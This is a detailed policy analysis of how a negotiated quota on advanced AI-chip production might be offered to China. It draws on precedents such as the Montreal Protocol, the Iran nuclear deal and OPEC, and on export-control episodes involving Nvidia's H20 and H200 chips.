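The official statements make it more likely that Beijing would discuss a quota, but they are weak evidence that it would accept one. MIRI, which also published the draft treaty, chose the most encouraging statements, and even these mostly call for rules, monitoring and emergency plans, all of which China could adopt without making fewer chips. Xi did make a specific commitment in November 2024, when he agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but that promise probably required neither country to give up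 anything it wanted. A Chinese limit on the size of domestic training runs, adopted for safety reasons, would be much better evidence that Beijing is willing to accept limits.

### Caps on aluminium and rare earths

China's government has limited production in some of its own industries. It caps aluminium smelting capacity at 45 million tonnes a year (Home, 2026, *Capped at home, China extends its aluminum dominance abroad*). According to a 中华网 commentary on the industry's profits, *利润翻倍铝价上涨4500万吨限产锁定供应铝行业进入黄金增长期* (2026), a company can add capacity only by closing at least as much elsewhere, and smelters run at nearly 99% of capacity.

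The cap restrains production but does not control it exactly. China made about 45 million tonnes of aluminium in 2025 and is on course to pass 46 million in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国今年原铝产量有望超4600万吨 创历史新高* (2026) ("China's primary aluminium output likely to exceed 46 million tonnes this year, a record high"). Either some smelters run above their rated capacity or total capacity has passed the cap. Home also finds that Chinese producers are increasingly developing smelters abroad. A chip agreement would therefore need to count output as well as capacity, and to cover fabs that Chinese companies might build in countries outside the agreement.

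Beijing also sets yearly quotas for mining and refining rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and divides them among a few state-controlled groups. It therefore has experience running national quotas, including stopping local governments from adding plants, and a chip quota would require similar administration. Officials already decide which chip designers get SMIC's advanced wafers.

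The fourth premise is right that China can run a quota, but these caps are not evidence that it would accept one from abroad. Beijing chose them for its own reasons and can raise them without asking anyone. They apply to industries China leads, while a chip quota would hold down one in which it is trying to catch up. Aluminium producers also profit from scarcity, and a cap on AI chips would bring China little of that benefit. The producers earned an average of 8,293 yuan (over $1,100) a tonne in the first half of 2026, up 155% from a year earlier, and 中华网 gives the cap as one reason.

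### A Chinese surge after 2030

Even if Chinese planners accepted the gloomy projections for 2028, they might still refuse a limit because they expect to do better afterwards. Huawei's main hope is LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies and wiring them so closely that they work as one. Huawei aims to use two layers of 5 nm-class dies to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031. According to Epoch AI, China can still import most of the tools for this stacking, and its packaging industry is already strong.

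Huawei has started using stacking in phone processors. It reports that the method raised the transistor density of its 2026 Kirin chip by 54%, though only part of the chip has two layers. The first AI chip to use stacking, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030.

Large AI dies will be harder to stack than phone-sized ones. At the defect rate used earlier, 70% of phone-sized dies work, so about half of the stacks made from two untested dies would have no faulty die. With 800 mm² dies, about 1% would. Huawei can avoid much of that loss by testing the dies first and stacking only good ones, but it would still lose some stacks in bonding, and large AI chips are much harder to cool than phone processors. Meanwhile, Nvidia is expected to start selling stacked chips made on a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028.

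Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up by 2030. But even if Huawei is still behind, China's share could start rising around then, provided the memory forecasts are right and stacking works. A freeze still in force would prevent that increase.

### Whether Washington would comply

Beijing has reason to doubt that the United States would keep to a limit. Castillo and Chan report that in September Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said "whoever wins AI, wins". Shortly before his talks with Xi that month, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. By 20 November, jacquesthibs reports, he was saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". New American restrictions on China's access to chips had taken effect the day before.

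Trump also left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A later president could likewise leave a chip agreement that China was complying with, whoever had signed it.

A broken agreement would hurt China more than the other side because most of the idle capacity would be outside China. After a 62% cut, fabs outside China would have about 650,000 advanced wafers a month of unused capacity, while China's quota would be about 7,600. Those idle lines could start as many wafers in one month as China could start in seven years under its quota. Most of the lines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so Washington could not simply order them to restart. But American companies are the fabs' largest customers for AI chips, and Beijing would expect the fabs to fill their orders. China could respond with about 12,400 wafers a month of its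 own idle capacity.

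## Growth room: ways a quota could rise

Growth room would let China's quota rise after the agreement starts, but it would also let China build more fabs, which it might keep if it left the agreement.

### Five forms of growth room

The table compares the main forms. The examples assume that China starts with 25,000 of the world's 500,000 advanced wafers a month, a share of 5%.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
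|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | China may always start 25,000 wafers a month, however small the world total | No growth above the minimum |
| Delay | The limit applies to China three years after it applies to others | Rewards a rush to build before the limit starts |
| Scheduled rise | China's share goes up one percentage point a year for ten years | Continues even if relations collapse |
| Rise tied to inspections | Each increase takes effect once inspectors confirm China's declaration | Whoever controls the inspectors can block it |
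| Right to reopen | The parties renegotiate the quota after three years | Guarantees talks but not a larger quota |

A guaranteed minimum matters most if the world total falls. If governments cut the total from 500,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, a 5% share would give China 10,000. A minimum of 25,000 would keep its output where it was and raise its share to 12.5%.

A delay lets China expand before accepting a limit. If its capacity grew by a third each year, the rate that Patel and colleagues expect for 2027, it would rise from 25,000 wafers a month to about 59,000 over a three-year delay. If negotiators also measured China's baseline at the end of the delay, every fab it finished by then would permanently raise its quota. A ceiling on output during the delay would limit the rush to build.

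The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives members a weak right to reopen its terms. They would hold a review conference every three years, but any amendment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States could block every increase. The right would help Beijing more if failed talks triggered a small automatic rise in its quota, such as half a percentage point a year until the two sides agreed on something else.

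Beijing would probably prefer a schedule, because it would know its future quota when it signed and would not need American consent for each increase. Washington would probably want to tie each increase to inspections.

### A share that rises on a schedule

The simplest schedule raises the share by the same amount every year. If s₀ is the starting share, s₁ the final share and N the number of years between them, the share after t years is:

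s(t) = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) × t/N

If the world total stays at 500,000 wafers a month, raising China's share from 5% to 15% over ten years adds one percentage point, or 5,000 wafers a month, to its quota each year. China's quota grows from 25,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, and the total for all other producers falls from 475,000 to 425,000.

That is about a tenth of what the others have at the start. It is also much less than the roughly 575,000 advanced wafers a month they would already have given up to join, since fabs outside China can now start about 1.05 million and would have to come down to 475,000.

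The results are very different if the world total is falling, which might happen if governments came to see AI as more dangerous. The table applies the same schedule to four cases.

| Change in world total | China in year 5 | China in year 10 | Others in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 75,000 | 425,000 |
| Falls 5% a year | 38,700 | 44,900 | 254,500 |
| Falls 10% a year | 29,500 | 26,200 | 148,200 |
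| Falls 15% a year | 22,200 | 14,800 | 83,700 |

China's share triples in every row, so its quota ends higher than it started only if the world total stays above a third of its original level. A fall of about 10.4% a year for ten years cancels the increase. If the total falls by 10% a year, China's quota peaks at about 29,500 wafers in the fourth and fifth years and then shrinks, so China would build new lines and close most of them within a few years.

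Adding a guaranteed minimum of 25,000 wafers would protect China in the worst case. China would then have about a quarter of the world total by year ten, and the other producers might not accept that while cutting their own output by more than 80%.

### China and the Montreal Protocol

China has accepted production limits that gave it time to grow first. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Under its original rules for developing countries, reproduced in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 5*, a country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years and let its use grow to that level in the meantime. China had about 1.15 billion people in 1990, so its ceiling would have been around 345,000 tonnes a year.

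After the delay, each country would measure its cuts from its average use in 1995 to 1997, or from the ceiling if that was lower. Governments signed before those years, so a country could raise its baseline by using more of the chemicals in the mid-1990s.

China did not join on those terms. The 1987 text promised developing countries only general help with aid and alternative technology. The parties agreed in London in June 1990 to create a fund, and China joined the treaty in June 1991. The amended article, also published by UNEP, states that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of funding and technology transfer. If a developing country can't comply because the help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other parties can't begin non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the case.

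Later limits followed the same order. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs, developing countries had to stop increasing production and use in 2013, then cut both by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025. They have to end nearly all of both by 2030. For the next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), China's limit began in 2024, and its first cut, 10%, is due in 2029.

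The HFC baseline can also be well above what a country was making, because it adds 65% of the country's HCFC baseline to its average HFC production for 2020 to 2022. Chip negotiators could similarly add a small percentage of SMIC's output on older processes to its baseline for advanced chips.

The Montreal case suggests that Beijing can accept a binding schedule if China is allowed to grow and gets help before the cuts begin, but it is weaker evidence about a limit on chips. China could phase out CFCs and still have refrigerators because other chemicals did the same job, while AI chips have no such substitute. The extra room for developing countries was also temporary, since the CFC and HCFC schedules end at or near zero for everyone. Montreal's ten-year delay would also be very long in AI.

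### China's climate targets

China took longer to accept an absolute limit on greenhouse gases. Its main international pledges came in this order:

| Date | Pledge |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | Cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40–45% from 2005 to 2020 |
| June 2015 | Cut it by 60–65% from 2005 to 2030, and reach peak emissions around 2030 |
| October 2021 | Reach the peak before 2030 and net zero before 2060 |
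| November 2025 | Cut net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10% below their peak by 2035 |

The 2009 pledge was an efficiency target, which allows total emissions to grow. If an economy triples in size while its emissions per unit of output fall by 45%, its total emissions still rise by 65%. The 2015 pledge was China's first under the Paris Agreement. China updated it in 2020 (Ji and Xu, 2025, *China beefs up climate response with new 2035 targets*) and formally submitted the update in 2021 (Carbon Brief, 2021, *Q&A*). China had now promised that its emissions would stop growing by a certain date, but it did not say how high they would be at that point.

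Xi Jinping announced the newest target in September 2025, and China submitted it to the UN climate convention on 3 November, according to IGSD's *A First Look at China's 2035 NDC* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) describes it as China's first absolute target for reducing emissions. It came sixteen years after the first pledge. Beijing still kept some control over the baseline, because a higher emissions peak allows higher emissions in 2035. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates national targets, calculates that the target would leave emissions 28% above their 2010 level, excluding land use and forestry.

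For chips, the same order would start with a limit on how fast output grows, then a date when growth stops, and finally a ceiling. A frozen share would require Beijing to start with the ceiling. China set a ceiling on emissions only when their growth was nearly over, and its advanced chip production is far from that stage. China's carbon dioxide emissions were on track to peak before 2030, according to UNEP's *China's 2035 Nationally Determined Contribution Report*.

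China's climate record is a better guide to what Beijing would offer than to what it would accept from others, because each country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement. A chip quota would be negotiated, as the Montreal Protocol's schedules were.

### Building up and leaving

The main objection to growth room is that a country could use its rising quota to build fabs, then leave the agreement and keep them. In the example with a constant world total, China's capacity would triple in ten years, from 25,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. If China used all of its capacity for Ascend 950s and had enough memory, this would raise the number of H100-equivalents it could make each year from about 3.8 million to about 11.5 million, at the illustrative yields used earlier.

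The United Arab Emirates left OPEC after a similar build-up of oil capacity. It had invested $150 billion in the expansion and wanted a higher quota to match, according to the research firm Enerdata. In 2025 it could produce 4.2 million barrels a day but averaged 3.4 million, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026). It announced its exit on 28 April 2026 and was out by 1 May.

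By September, the UAE was producing 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota would have allowed, according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The state oil company disputes the data. One analyst thinks the increase came mainly from the country's willingness to take risks in restarting exports during the Iran war. Still, the UAE could not have raised output so quickly without idle capacity, which had given it a reason to resent the quota.

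On paper, the draft treaty would prevent a country from leaving with its fabs. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them, under supervision. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this is meant to ensure the departing state can't pursue superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go further than the precedents they could readily find. They also acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. A government that left in order to make more chips would be unlikely to give up its lithography machines. Beijing might also refuse to sign a treaty that required it to surrender its fabs if it left.

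Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could install switches in each other's chip clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either method would reduce the value of the chips a country had already made under the agreement, but its fabs could still make new chips without these controls.

Equipment limits keep China's fab capacity close to its quota. In the constant-total example, China needs enough new machines each year to make another 5,000 wafers a month, and the Executive Council could approve only that many. If China then left the agreement, it would keep the fabs it had built to fill its quota but have little spare capacity. However, under the draft, the council must judge each equipment sale partly by the risk that the buyer will withdraw. American officials could cite that risk every year, so China couldn't count on being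 able to use a scheduled rise unless the agreement also required the council to approve the machines for it.

Inspectors could seal any capacity above the quota. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal that China and five other powers negotiated with Iran, did this with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had more than 19,000 and could keep 5,060 enriching, according to *Section 3* of the Arms Control Association's guide to the deal. It had to remove most of the rest, along with their pipes and pumps, and store them under seals that alerted inspectors to tampering. Together with limits on uranium stocks, this was meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to more than a year.

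The deal also let Iran introduce advanced centrifuges after ten years, but until the end of year 13 it had to remove an equal amount of older capacity. If a new centrifuge did the work of seven old ones, Iran had to remove seven old ones. A chip agreement would need a similar rule for tools that let a fab process more wafers.

Sealing lithography machines would give other countries some warning, because a fab would need time to reinstall and recalibrate them. But a seal can't stop a government that openly abandons the agreement. Iran began to exceed the limits in its nuclear deal in 2019, the year after the United States left the deal. Beijing might want seals anyway, since most of the idle capacity would be outside China and sealing it would delay an American breakout too.

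If each increase depends on an inspection, a country that cheats or leaves also loses its future increases. This threat is strongest in the early years. By year ten in the example, China would have three times its original capacity and no further increases to lose. A slower schedule, or a new one negotiated before the first ran out, would give China a reason to stay.

Beijing would also worry that Washington could hold up a favourable inspection report. The Iran deal addressed a similar problem by setting a deadline. Its next stage was due after eight years, or earlier if inspectors reached their broader conclusion about Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. The lack of a favourable report therefore could not delay the next stage indefinitely. A chip agreement could also set a deadline for each increase and let inspectors stop it only if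 they found a violation.

### What extra wafers are worth without better equipment

Extra wafers would raise China's share of new computing power by fewer percentage points than its share of wafers. In the earlier comparison, a TSMC wafer of Nvidia B300s provided about seven times as much computing power as an SMIC wafer of Ascend 950s. If every advanced wafer went into AI chips and that ratio held, 5% of the world's wafers would give China about 0.7% of new computing power, and 15% would give it about 2.5%. Moving 50,000 wafers a month from other producers to China would also reduce the world's new computing power by about 9%, which supporters of a limit might welcome.

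Better tools could achieve nearly as much as a larger quota. If SMIC raised its yield on the Ascend 950's dies from the illustrative 35% to 80%, it would get as many working dies from 25,000 wafers as it would from about 57,000 at the lower yield. To reach 80%, it would need more of the inspection and measurement machines that American controls make hard to buy. China would also need more high-bandwidth memory before it could turn many of the extra dies into its best AI chips.

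If the draft treaty's limits on research stopped TSMC from developing denser processes, extra wafers would be more valuable to China because TSMC's progress would no longer cancel out China's growth in wafers. But the limits do not distinguish developing a new technology from catching up with an existing one, so work on a Chinese EUV machine might count as restricted research, even though ASML has sold such machines for years.

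China could also use the wafers for other products. At the illustrative yields, 50,000 wafers a month are enough for nearly 190 million phone processors a year, which need neither high-bandwidth memory nor the newest process. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi now relies on TSMC to make its own processor, so a rising quota on all advanced wafers could help China become more self-reliant even if it never caught up in AI chips. If the quota covered only AI chips, Beijing would have more reason to bargain for equipment than for a higher percentage.

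## What could be offered to Beijing

Other countries could offer China more than equipment in return for accepting a small quota. They could sell it memory or finished AI chips, let foreign fabs make chips that Chinese companies design, or accept limits of their own. The United States can't deliver most of these alone, and China would lose some of them as soon as a partner changed its policy.

| Offer | Whose consent it needs besides Washington's | What China keeps if the offer ends |
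|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands and Japan | The machines, while it can get parts and servicing |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | South Korea | Memory already delivered |
| Finished AI chips | Taiwan | Chips already delivered, for a few years |
| Access to foreign fabs | Taiwan and South Korea | Chips already delivered |
| Verified limits on American production and use | Taiwan, for production | Only the time it has gained |

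Finished chips are the only item on the list that Washington has recently offered on a large scale, so Nvidia's licensed sales are the best evidence of how Beijing responds.

### Nvidia's licensed sales

Nvidia introduced the H20 for the Chinese market in late 2023. Its low processing power made it poor for training large models, but its fast memory made it well suited to running finished ones (inference). On 9 April 2025, the day American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 125%, the Commerce Department restricted the H20 by letter. In July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, and four days later the company announced that the government had promised it licences.

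Rhodium Group notes that administration officials then said for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted it in return for rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Lutnick also said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

Chinese officials had little reason to treat Nvidia's H20 chips as a dependable supply. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia said it could not. Officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that October.

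Washington made a much better offer in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but on their way to China they have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). An American laboratory has to check each shipment, buyers have to certify that they won't use the chips for military purposes, and sales to China can't exceed half of Nvidia's American sales.

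By the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. None of the chips had shipped by then, but the full allowance comes to about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or 85% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

H200 deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors.

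ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which can't power them.

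By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, spoke only of "national security dynamics" changing its market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

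The revenue and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. Even at $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s. Either Nvidia recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in another quarter, or it had not yet recorded them, or the anonymous estimate of 600,000 is too high.

### What Beijing was refusing

The Chinese government was reluctant about Nvidia's chips, but Chinese companies clearly want them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including the rest of the server, while Huawei was quoting about 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT card with half the computing power.

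One explanation is that Beijing distrusts a supply that Washington can cut off. The H20's history supports this, as does the end of H200 shipments less than a year after Trump announced them. But distrust alone doesn't explain why Beijing left most of the chips across the border. It would be a reason to import as many as possible while the licences lasted, because Washington can't take back a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre.

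Beijing's desire to protect the market for Chinese chips explains this better. Officials were willing to admit some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted to keep inference for domestic suppliers. Software also matters, because developers who write for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to Huawei's. Each large purchase therefore makes the next cut-off more damaging. Lutnick had said publicly that the US planned to create this dependence.

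Beijing does not seem to object to every foreign chip. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. But these are only orders, and Nvidia has excluded Chinese data-centre revenue from its forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

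A more reliable supply of foreign chips would persuade Beijing to admit more of them, but probably not as many as Chinese companies would like to buy. A production quota could remove one reason to restrict imports, which is that they take customers from Huawei. If Huawei could make only a third of its present output, it would sell every chip whether or not Nvidia was in the market. Beijing would still worry about depending on foreign chips, and would worry more as imports grew.

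### Why equipment is worth more than chips

A chipmaking machine can work for a decade or more, far longer than an AI chip stays useful. Suppose China got the tools for one more production line that started 5,000 wafers a month and made only Ascend 950s. At the illustrative yields used earlier, and with enough memory, the line would produce about 765,000 H100-equivalents every year, more than all the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong.

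Under a quota, China couldn't use new chipmaking machines to exceed its limit. If the quota counted wafers, better machines would still give China more working chips from each wafer. If it counted computing power, they would mostly make the same output cheaper. In that case, the machines would be most valuable to Beijing as insurance, because China would still have them if the agreement collapsed. American officials would object for this reason, since they can stop chip sales in a crisis but can't take back machines already in China.

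Rhodium Group distinguishes "transactional" export controls, which Washington uses for bargaining, from "foundational" ones, which are meant to hold back Chinese chip production. In 2025 the administration restricted chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 chip, then relented on both, but it left the controls on chipmaking equipment in place. Rhodium Group expected the equipment controls to remain, and pointed out that Nvidia also has a commercial interest in keeping them, because Huawei needs the equipment to compete.

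Washington could relax its export controls in stages. It might start with spare parts and servicing, and a promise not to punish past purchases. The next stage could be inspection, measurement, etching and deposition tools. In 2024, SMIC's shortage of these tools was worse than its shortage of lithography machines. American companies make many of them, so Washington would need less cooperation from allies than it would for lithography machines. EUV machines would be the last and most valuable concession, though SMIC would need years to install them and reach good yields.

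Chinese fabs' purchases are strong evidence that they want foreign tools. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and Huawei spent billions on tools in 2024. The government is more selective than the fabs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with more leeway for advanced lines that Chinese toolmakers can't yet equip. If export controls on equipment were loosened, Beijing would probably respond as it did with the H200, by buying what China can't make and protecting the market for the rest, but China can't yet make as much of the equipment it needs as it can of the chips.

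### The MATCH Act

Congress is moving in the opposite direction. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they missed that deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would also cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

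The MATCH Act's prospects have improved quickly. Stanciuc links its growing support to press reports connecting Huang, who resigned in November, with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing has denied that she was a spy. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the MATCH Act among three bills to be attached, and reports that negotiators softened it. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but ASML would now be able to do so with American permission.

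If the bill passes, SMIC could suffer even if it never buys another foreign machine. Lithography machines need regular maintenance to keep chip layers aligned, and a fab without it will tend to lose yield well before its machines stop. China's baseline could then fall while negotiators are still discussing it.

The bill would also make equipment relief harder to offer. A president can ask the Commerce Department to relax its own rules, but he would need Congress to change a law that requires the department to act, unless the final text lets him waive it. If Congress did vote for relief as part of an agreement, Beijing would benefit because a later president would find that relief harder to withdraw.

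The Netherlands has its own export controls and could keep them even if Washington dropped its demands. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Both were objecting to American law being applied in their country, so their objections don't show that the Dutch government would willingly sell to China.

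But ASML has a financial reason to oppose the bill, which puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese toolmakers develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. If he is right, relief from equipment controls will be worth less to Beijing with each year that Washington waits.

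### Memory and foreign fabs

Allowing HBM exports is probably the easiest hardware concession to make. It would help China quickly, because Huawei has been shorter of memory than of logic dies, without giving China new factories. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted HBM controls eased as part of a trade deal.

With enough HBM, Huawei could have built its 750,000 Ascend 950PRs as 950DTs, which are more useful but would use no more of a quota measured in H100-equivalents. South Korean memory makers would have good reason to support HBM sales to China, since they would need other customers if a global limit cut Nvidia's output by 62%. Washington would worry that China might stockpile the extra memory for a breakout. Beijing might worry that CXMT would have to compete with better Korean products just as it started making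 its own HBM.

Access to TSMC would give China more computing power per wafer than SMIC can. At the earlier ratio of about seven to one, 1,100 wafers a month at TSMC would match the 7,600 at SMIC that a frozen share might leave China. China would need more than 1,100, however, because part of Nvidia's advantage comes from its chip designs rather than TSMC's manufacturing.

Huawei showed how much it wants access to TSMC when it got dies made there through Sophgo and, according to Rhodium Group, a second Chinese design firm, PowerAir. Beijing's view is harder to guess. Chinese phone makers use TSMC openly, but Washington could cut off AI chips from TSMC at any time, just as it could Nvidia's.

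Taiwan might refuse as well. Its government put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list in June 2025, and approving the deal would help a country that claims its territory. Negotiators would also have to decide whose quota the wafers would count toward. If it were Taiwan's, each wafer made for a Chinese designer would mean one fewer for Nvidia or Apple. Using China's quota instead would require Beijing to give up some of its own fabs' output in exchange.

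### Limits on the United States and penalties for China

Verified American limits could be worth more to China than any of these sales. If an agreement held Nvidia at its 2026 output, the company would make 70 million fewer H100-equivalents in 2028, which would narrow the gap between the two countries more than any plausible volume of imports. A ban on the largest training runs would also help China, because it would apply to chips already installed as well as new ones.

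So far the United States has nothing binding to offer. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to develop AI more slowly, OpenAI suspended work on training its strongest models, and leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators meanwhile blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. A company can drop a voluntary pledge at any time, and Chinese inspectors have no right to check whether it is being kept. Beijing has not publicly asked for limits on American chip production, but it usually argues that the largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first, which suggests it would want such limits.

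Penalties for staying outside an agreement might add some pressure. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. For AI chips, though, Washington has already imposed most of the obvious penalties. It could still cut off servicing and spare parts, or add more Chinese companies to the Entity List. If the MATCH Act takes effect before any talks, Washington will have used part of this leverage without getting anything in return.

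China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. Rhodium Group sees the resumption of H20 chip sales to China partly as a response to that pressure. The Next Web reported that in May 2026 Chinese rare-earth exports were still about 50% below their earlier level. New penalties on China could therefore lead Washington to make concessions to get Chinese export restrictions lifted.

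### Two illustrative packages

The two packages below are hypothetical examples for analysis, and nobody has proposed either. They count only Nvidia's and Huawei's output. Both assume that an agreement cuts the two firms' combined output by 62%, from 23.9 million H100-equivalents a year to 9.1 million, and holds it there for ten years.

In the import package, China's share stays at its 2026 level of 3.7%, but it can buy 1.2 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips each year. In the home-production package, China gets no guaranteed imports, but it keeps its present output and raises it on a schedule until it makes 17% of the total in year ten, roughly its share of the world's population.

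| Million H100-equivalents | Import package | Home-production package |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production in year 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Chinese production in year 10 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| Chinese imports each year | 1.20 | 0 |
| China's new computing power over ten years | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Left for everyone else in year 1 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Left for everyone else in year 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

China gets about a quarter more computing power from the import package as long as the sales continue. If they stop within seven years, China ends up no better off. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, and H200 shipments lasted only a few months, so Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to count on seven years of sales.

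Beijing would also have to let in at least six times as many chips each year as it was reportedly ready to approve in 2026. It might help if Nvidia delivered two years' worth in advance, or if the agreement let China restart idle production lines should deliveries stop. At their present output, those lines could replace a little under half of the missing imports. China would also want an assurance that nobody could disable the chips remotely. That could be awkward, because the Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips.

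The import package would face opposition from both parties in Washington. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the H200 licences "dangerous" in May, and on the eve of the September summit Senate Democrats pressed Trump again over chip controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). The AI Overwatch Act, a bill championed by a Republican senator, would ban sales of chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. American companies would object too, because under a cap every chip that goes to China is one they can't buy, and the package would take about 14% of Nvidia's permitted output. Its supporters could answer that China would build no new fabs and that Washington could stop the sales if China broke the agreement, though the possibility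 of a cutoff is what would worry Beijing most.

The home-production package fits China's policy of self-reliance much better. Chinese output never falls, and no American official decides each year how many chips China gets. Beijing would object to the ceiling. In Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, eight to twelve times its quota in year ten. Officials who believe that estimate would want a steeper schedule or a shorter agreement.

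American critics would say that the package lets China expand while everyone else cuts back, and that China would keep the new capacity if it left the agreement. But the expansion is small. At the illustrative yields, the additional 0.65 million H100-equivalents would need about 4,300 more wafers a month. SMIC could also produce them without more wafers by raising its yield from 35% to about 61%, if it had enough memory. Washington could therefore refuse to relax most of its equipment controls and still expect that China could fill its quota, although Beijing would want at least a guarantee of parts and servicing.

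Negotiators could also combine the two, using imports to fill the gap while Chinese production grows. China would buy 0.65 million H100-equivalents in year one and fewer each year after that, reaching zero in year ten. It would get as much computing power as under the import package, but with about a quarter of the imports, and an import cut-off would hurt it less each year. But Congress would have to tolerate both chip sales to China and a growing Chinese chip industry, and the bills it is now considering would restrict both.
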